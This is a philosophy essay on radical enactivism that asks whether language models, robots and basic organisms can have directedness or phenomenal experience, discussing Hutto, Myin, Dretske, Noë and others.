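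In *Large Models of What?* (2024), Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann conclude that language models, in their present form, can't be linguistic agents in the way that human beings are. They argue that human language is something people do together, with bodies and with something to lose, and not a complete object that data could capture. Their example is algospeak, the altered vocabulary that people use to get past automatic moderation online, such as "unalive" for "kill". People invent these words because they could lose an audience or an account.

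That conclusion has little direct bearing on basic minds, since a frog isn't a linguistic agent either. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions are more relevant, but radical enactivists don't accept all of them, since a system need not generate its own norms if selection history can supply them. Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a language model isn't directly affected by its own activity. This is true of a model's weights in ordinary use, but in reinforcement learning the model's answers help determine how its weights change.

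The interaction condition separates robots from chatbots better than the others do. A chatbot usually runs only when somebody writes to it. A robot that searches a building for cans keeps changing what its camera receives, and might do so all day without an instruction. Language models that work for hours with tools fall somewhere in between. Barandiaran and Almendros don't extend their verdict to robots that use the new technology, and say it is too early to judge how successful these will be.

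Their condition about individuality would still exclude the can-collecting robot, because collecting cans doesn't produce or repair the robot. Birhane and McGann's requirement of precariousness would also exclude it, if it were applied to basic minds. These are the autopoietic enactivists' reasons for tying mind to self-maintenance, and they count against a robot however it learned. The particular problem with language models is that they have had so little contact with most of the things their text is about, and a robot that learns by handling cans doesn't have that problem.

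## Whether a basic mind has experience

Even if training has made cans the target of a robot's reach, the robot may feel nothing when it grips one. Philosophers use "phenomenal experience" for what it is like for a subject to perceive, feel or act. Hutto and Myin deny that experience needs content, so on their view a mind without content could still have experience. This leaves open which basic minds do have it, and they say much less about that.

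### Feeling without describing

Many philosophers think that the way an experience feels depends on how it represents the world. On their view, a straight stick half under water looks bent because the perceiver's experience inaccurately represents it as bent. Hutto and Myin accept that the stick looks bent, but they deny that its look is accurate or inaccurate. If the look prompts somebody to judge that the stick is bent, only the judgement is false.

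A frog without content could therefore feel hunger or nothing at all. In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin say that basic cognition is directed at things but "doesn't necessarily imply phenomenality", though "in some cases" an organism's responses are also "phenomenally charged". Elsewhere they describe "our most elementary ways of engaging with the world" as both directed and phenomenally charged. These passages are consistent if "our" refers to human beings. But none of them gives a test for experience in other creatures, so they don't settle whether a frog feels anything when it snaps, or a bacterium when it swims.

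### Experience as something an organism does

Hutto and Myin give an account of what experience is in the creatures that have it. Hutto holds that how an emotional response feels is identical with a pattern of an organism's activity in its surroundings. On this view, a walker's fear of a dog is her activity of tensing, watching and backing away, as she lives through it, rather than something extra that accompanies it.

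This identity is meant to dissolve the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process should come with experience. Myin and Zahnoun (2018), in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, develop the reasoning. In the 1950s, U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart identified experiences with processes in the brain. Myin and Zahnoun identify them instead with interactions between an organism and its environment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

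1. A thing can cause or produce only something other than itself.
2. Experiences are identical with certain interactions between organisms and their environments.
3. So those interactions don't cause or produce experiences.
4. So nobody has to explain how they do.

Myin and Zahnoun compare this to the discovery that Clark Kent is Superman. We can ask for evidence that they are the same man, but it makes no sense to ask how Clark Kent gives rise to Superman. They also say the hard problem seems so difficult because a person can live through an experience or describe it from outside, but can't do both at once with the same experience. Similarly, a person can see a Necker cube, a line drawing of a box, in either of two orientations but not both at once.

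If the identity holds, the hard problem seems to rest on a mistake, so the argument depends mostly on the evidence for the identity. Myin and Zahnoun look for this evidence by asking which candidate fits what we already know about experience. Experience always belongs to somebody with a point of view, and it involves feelings such as fear and pleasure. Organisms fit this description because each acts from a particular place and has needs of its own. Experience also varies with what the organism does. A sponge feels soft while we squeeze it, but the softness fades when we stop. If we squeeze too hard, we feel our own opposing hand instead. Chocolate tastes different when we chew it than when we let it melt.

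These details are weaker evidence than Myin and Zahnoun suggest. If squeezing the sponge caused a separate feeling in the brain, that feeling would also change with the squeezing. Place and Smart could therefore accept all the details about the sponge, and they could use the same reasoning about identity to dismiss the hard problem. We need cases in which the feeling or the squeezing occurs or changes without the other to choose between the two identities.

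Neurophenomenologists follow Francisco Varela in combining careful descriptions of experience with measurements of the brain. In *Never Mind the Gap*, Kirchhoff and Hutto (2016) recommend that they adopt a strict identity thesis, arguing that their research can't deal with the hard problem without it. *Identity or Dynamic Structure?*, a commentary on the article, objects that it isn't clear what Kirchhoff and Hutto mean by identity.

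### Dreaming of a sponge

A person can dream of squeezing a soft sponge with nothing in her hand. Roberts (2017) explains in *Phenomenological constraints* that Hutto and Myin consider dreams, imagination and locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralysed. Some philosophers infer from such cases that experience depends only on the brain. Hutto and Myin are suspicious of this inference, but they want their theory to hold even if it is correct. They therefore describe experience as activity, "perhaps only neural", that accompanies an organism's dealings with its environment.

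Hutto and Myin allow that activity in one organ may be enough for experience. Froese finds this at odds with the rest of their theory. When they discuss basic cognition, they deny that we can pick out any part of an organism's activity, short of its whole response, as the cognitive part. They also appeal to interactions with the environment, such as squeezing a sponge, to dissolve the hard problem.

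The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. A frog might need its whole body and a fly to be directed at the fly, while what it feels depends only on its brain. But Roberts shows that the allowance damages the argument for identity. He distinguishes explaining what something consists of from explaining what brought it about. A tornado, for example, consists of rotating air and is brought about by pressure fronts meeting. Hutto and Myin want to show that an experience consists of an interaction, on the grounds that the two have a similar structure. When we press on a table, we feel it push back, and the pressing is itself an exchange of forces. But if the feeling is entirely in the brain, pressing on the table only helps to bring it about, as the pressure fronts do with the tornado, and the similarity no longer gives us a reason to identify the feeling with the interaction.

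Roberts concludes that radical enactivists should give up the purely neural option if they want to close the gap between mind and body. Myin and Zahnoun's version does this, at least for the experiences they discuss, because it makes the environment part of what an experience is. But they then have to explain the dreamed sponge. Myin and Jan Degenaar, whom Froese quotes, propose that experience in dreams depends almost entirely on how past interactions have attuned a person to the world. This may explain why the dreamed sponge feels soft, since real sponges gave way when the dreamer squeezed them. But those sponges belong to the dream's history, and the dream itself seems to consist of what is happening in the sleeper.

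Roberts mentions that one could also deny that perceiving something and hallucinating it are experiences of the same kind. A radical enactivist could extend this to dreams and say that only the waking feeling is an interaction with a sponge. That would preserve the identity between experience and interaction for perception, but it wouldn't explain the dream in the same way. It would also make it harder to claim that experience in general is interaction with the environment.

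### What history explains

In *Truly Enactive Emotion*, Hutto identifies experience with the way certain creatures respond and says that what set them up to respond that way is "a different matter". He adds that neither directedness nor feeling reduces to the other. This suggests that the two depend on history differently. Selection history helps determine what a frog's snap is directed at, but it may explain only how frogs came to have whatever feelings they have.

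A thing's history can be part of what makes it have a property, or it can only explain how the thing came to have it. For example, a banknote is genuine only if the right bank issued it, so its history is part of what makes it genuine. Its history also explains how it came to be green, but a perfect forgery with a different history is just as green.

Myin and Zahnoun seem to treat experience more like the colour. They say that evolution gradually produced organisms with a perspective, for which things could go well or badly, and that occupying such a perspective is having experience. No special ingredient was added at any stage. Evolution therefore explains how experience arose, but experience itself is identical with what an organism does. But they also say that we should understand experience through "past and current interactions with the environment". A radical enactivist could take this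 to mean that an activity counts as a certain experience only if it has a certain past. Myin and Zahnoun's argument allows this reading but doesn't require it.

In *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Fred Dretske holds that the character of an experience depends on the properties it represents things as having. What it represents depends on what the creature's senses have the evolved function of indicating. Suppose the same type of nervous state evolved to indicate red things in one species and green things in another. On Dretske's view, members of the two species could be in physically identical states yet have different colour experiences.

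Hutto and Myin say they adopt Dretske's basic apparatus, except for the idea that experiences have the function of telling us how things are. This exception matters more for experience than for directedness. In Dretske's theory, history gives a state its function, the function gives it content, and the content gives the experience its character. Without content, the last two steps fail. Radical enactivists can still use history to explain what a response is directed at, but they would need a new argument to show that history also determines how the response feels.

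Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Donald Davidson, illustrates the difference. Suppose his first act is to squeeze a sponge. Dretske accepts that Swampman feels nothing, since his senses have no functions. But if experience is present activity, Swampman feels the softness that Davidson would feel, because he does exactly what Davidson would do. On a selection theory, his squeeze is still not directed at anything, so he would have feeling without directedness. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and feels nothing would be the opposite case.

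Myin and Zahnoun might prefer to dismiss Swampman. They set aside the idea of an experience that a "quantum accident" brings into existence for a single moment, on the grounds that nothing could explain it and that naturalists should ignore such miracles. But Swampman persists after his miraculous origin. He has a body, needs and a point of view, and he deals with the world as other people do. He has everything that Myin and Zahnoun use to make experience intelligible except an evolutionary past. If they deny that he feels the sponge, they must make that past part of what experience is, which brings them much closer to Dretske.

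### Interests and concern

If a bacterium feels nothing, it is hard to see why anything should matter to it. Froese asks how a basic mind could pursue interests without feeling even "a basic sense of concern". His question suggests the following argument:

1. Basic minds pursue interests.
2. A creature can pursue an interest only if something matters to it.
3. Nothing matters to a creature that feels nothing.
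4. So every basic mind feels something.

Hutto and Myin accept that basic minds pursue interests but reject the conclusion, so they must deny one of the premises in between. The premise about feeling is easier to deny, and some of Froese's fellow autopoietic enactivists seem to deny it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ezequiel Di Paolo and his co-authors describe an organism's concern as a concern to keep living, and they find concern or caring in all action, perception and emotion. Yet Mog Stapleton wrote in 2022 that autopoietic enactivists need not think a bacterium experiences the value that things have for it. Froese therefore needs a reason to think that bacteria feel concern and don't just keep themselves alive.

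Froese's question raises another difficulty for Hutto and Myin, who believe that some creatures with interests have experience and others don't, but don't say what makes the difference. Myin and Zahnoun begin to answer this by tracing the perspective that they identify with experience to an organism's need to act to go on existing. But a bacterium also has to act to survive. If that is enough, bacteria have experience, and Hutto and Myin were wrong to suggest that only some basic minds do. Myin and Zahnoun can avoid this result because they say that experience emerged gradually, with "specific forms of organization". But they don't specify the forms, so we can't tell whether frogs have experience, or whether a machine could.

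### How the world shows up

Noë, a sensorimotor enactivist, thinks that radical enactivists leave out the main thing a theory of mind should explain. In *The enactive approach* (2021), he calls this presence, meaning that the world shows up for us in experience. When we see a tomato, we see only the side facing us, but we have a sense of a whole tomato with a back. We also see it as something to eat, in a room that continues behind our heads. In Noë's theory, the back is present because we know in practice how to bring it into view by moving.

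Hutto and Myin deny that perception refers to anything or can be accurate. Noë objects that this leaves nothing for an animal to be aware of. An experience would then be like a sensation inside the animal that prompts a response. He compares this to Descartes's view that objects stimulate the senses, the stimulation causes qualities in consciousness, and we infer the objects from these qualities. Hutto and Myin also argue that because nothing inside an animal represents a sunset, the animal's experience of the sunset has no content. Noë objects that this follows only if an animal must have a representation inside it of whatever it experiences, which enactivists usually reject.

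Hutto and Myin replied in *Re-affirming experience, presence, and the world*, disputing the charge that they deny any of the three. Their definition of content supports part of their defence, because a sunset may show up for somebody even if seeing it isn't true or false. Noë doesn't believe that perception represents the world either, so he can't argue that there is no presence without representation. The definition also weakens his complaint about the gap in their reasoning, because he attributes to them a stronger conclusion than they need.

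But this defence shows only that radical enactivism leaves room for presence, and Noë wants an explanation of it. Selection history is unlikely to supply one, because it doesn't settle how a thing appears to an animal. Myin and Zahnoun's identity theory does better, since an experience that partly consists of handling a tomato can't be entirely inside the perceiver. If experience is only neural, Noë's comparison with Descartes becomes much more apt. The back of the tomato is a problem in either case, because the perceiver isn't interacting with it yet. Hutto and Myin could say that past dealings with solid things have attuned her to it. They would then have to show that this attunement differs from the practical knowledge they removed from Noë's theory.

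### What a machine would need

None of these accounts allows us to move directly from a robot's training to its feelings. An attempt to do so might look like this:

1. Training has made cans the target of the robot's reach.
2. Anything whose responses have targets has experience.
3. So the robot has experience.

Radical enactivists can't use the second step, because their theory allows a creature to be directed at something without having experience. A training history alone can support at most a claim about directedness, so a claim about experience needs another premise.

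Dretske's theory comes closest to supplying a premise about history. If functions that come from history fix the character of experience, the right training might give a robot experience as well as targets. But Dretske traces the functions of the senses to evolution and the functions of beliefs to learning. He also requires experiences to supply information to a system that can learn to use it. The Sussex robot's camera patches evolved along with its controller, which would make it a better candidate than a robot with fixed senses and a trained controller, but it didn't learn anything during its trials. Radical enactivists can't adopt this premise without also accepting content.

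A functionalist could say that a robot feels pain if its states play the right roles. Hilary Putnam supported functionalism by pointing out that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can presumably all feel pain, although their brains are very unlikely to share a single physical and chemical state. Myin and Zahnoun reply that we can't know in advance which similarities matter. For some purposes we can class many drugs together as painkillers, but a patient with an allergy needs to know exactly which drug she is taking. They also suspect that cognition may require coordination on so many levels that only certain kinds of system can achieve it, and that a computer model would simulate this coordination without having it. Their argument gives us a reason to examine actual machines, but it doesn't prove that no machine could have experience.

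Froese would require a machine to be alive, because he thinks concern comes from the precariousness of living things. Someone who accepted that precariousness matters, but not that life is required, could say that a machine would have experience if it had to keep itself in existence. The can-collecting robot doesn't meet this condition, and Stapleton's remark about bacteria suggests that meeting it might not be enough.

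*Can artificial systems become conscious?* starts from a more permissive premise, tracing consciousness to a closed loop between a cognitive system, a body and an environment. None of the three has to be biological, and the body and environment may even be simulations. A robot has such a loop whenever moving towards a can changes its camera image. Fitzpatrick's simulated agents also had one when they slid towards falling circles, and few people would say that they felt anything. The premise is more plausible if the loop must also include constant regulation of the body's internal condition, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio regards as the basis of consciousness, but the robot may do very little of that.

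Finally, somebody could argue that if experience consists of bodily interaction with the world, as enactivists claim, a robot that interacts in the right way has experience. *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy* considers this argument but objects that enactivists don't explain why action should bring experience with it. They also need to distinguish actions from mere movements. If an action is a movement by a conscious subject, we have to know whether the robot is conscious before we can call its movements actions. Hutto's version faces the same difficulty, because he identifies experiences with the activities of "sentient beings". That may be true, but it can't help us find out whether a robot is sentient.

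All of these premises except Dretske's concern what a machine is like now, or how it now deals with its surroundings. On a selection theory, a trained robot is directed at cans, but a duplicate that arose by chance is not. But if either robot felt the can in its gripper because of its present organisation or activity, the other would feel it too.
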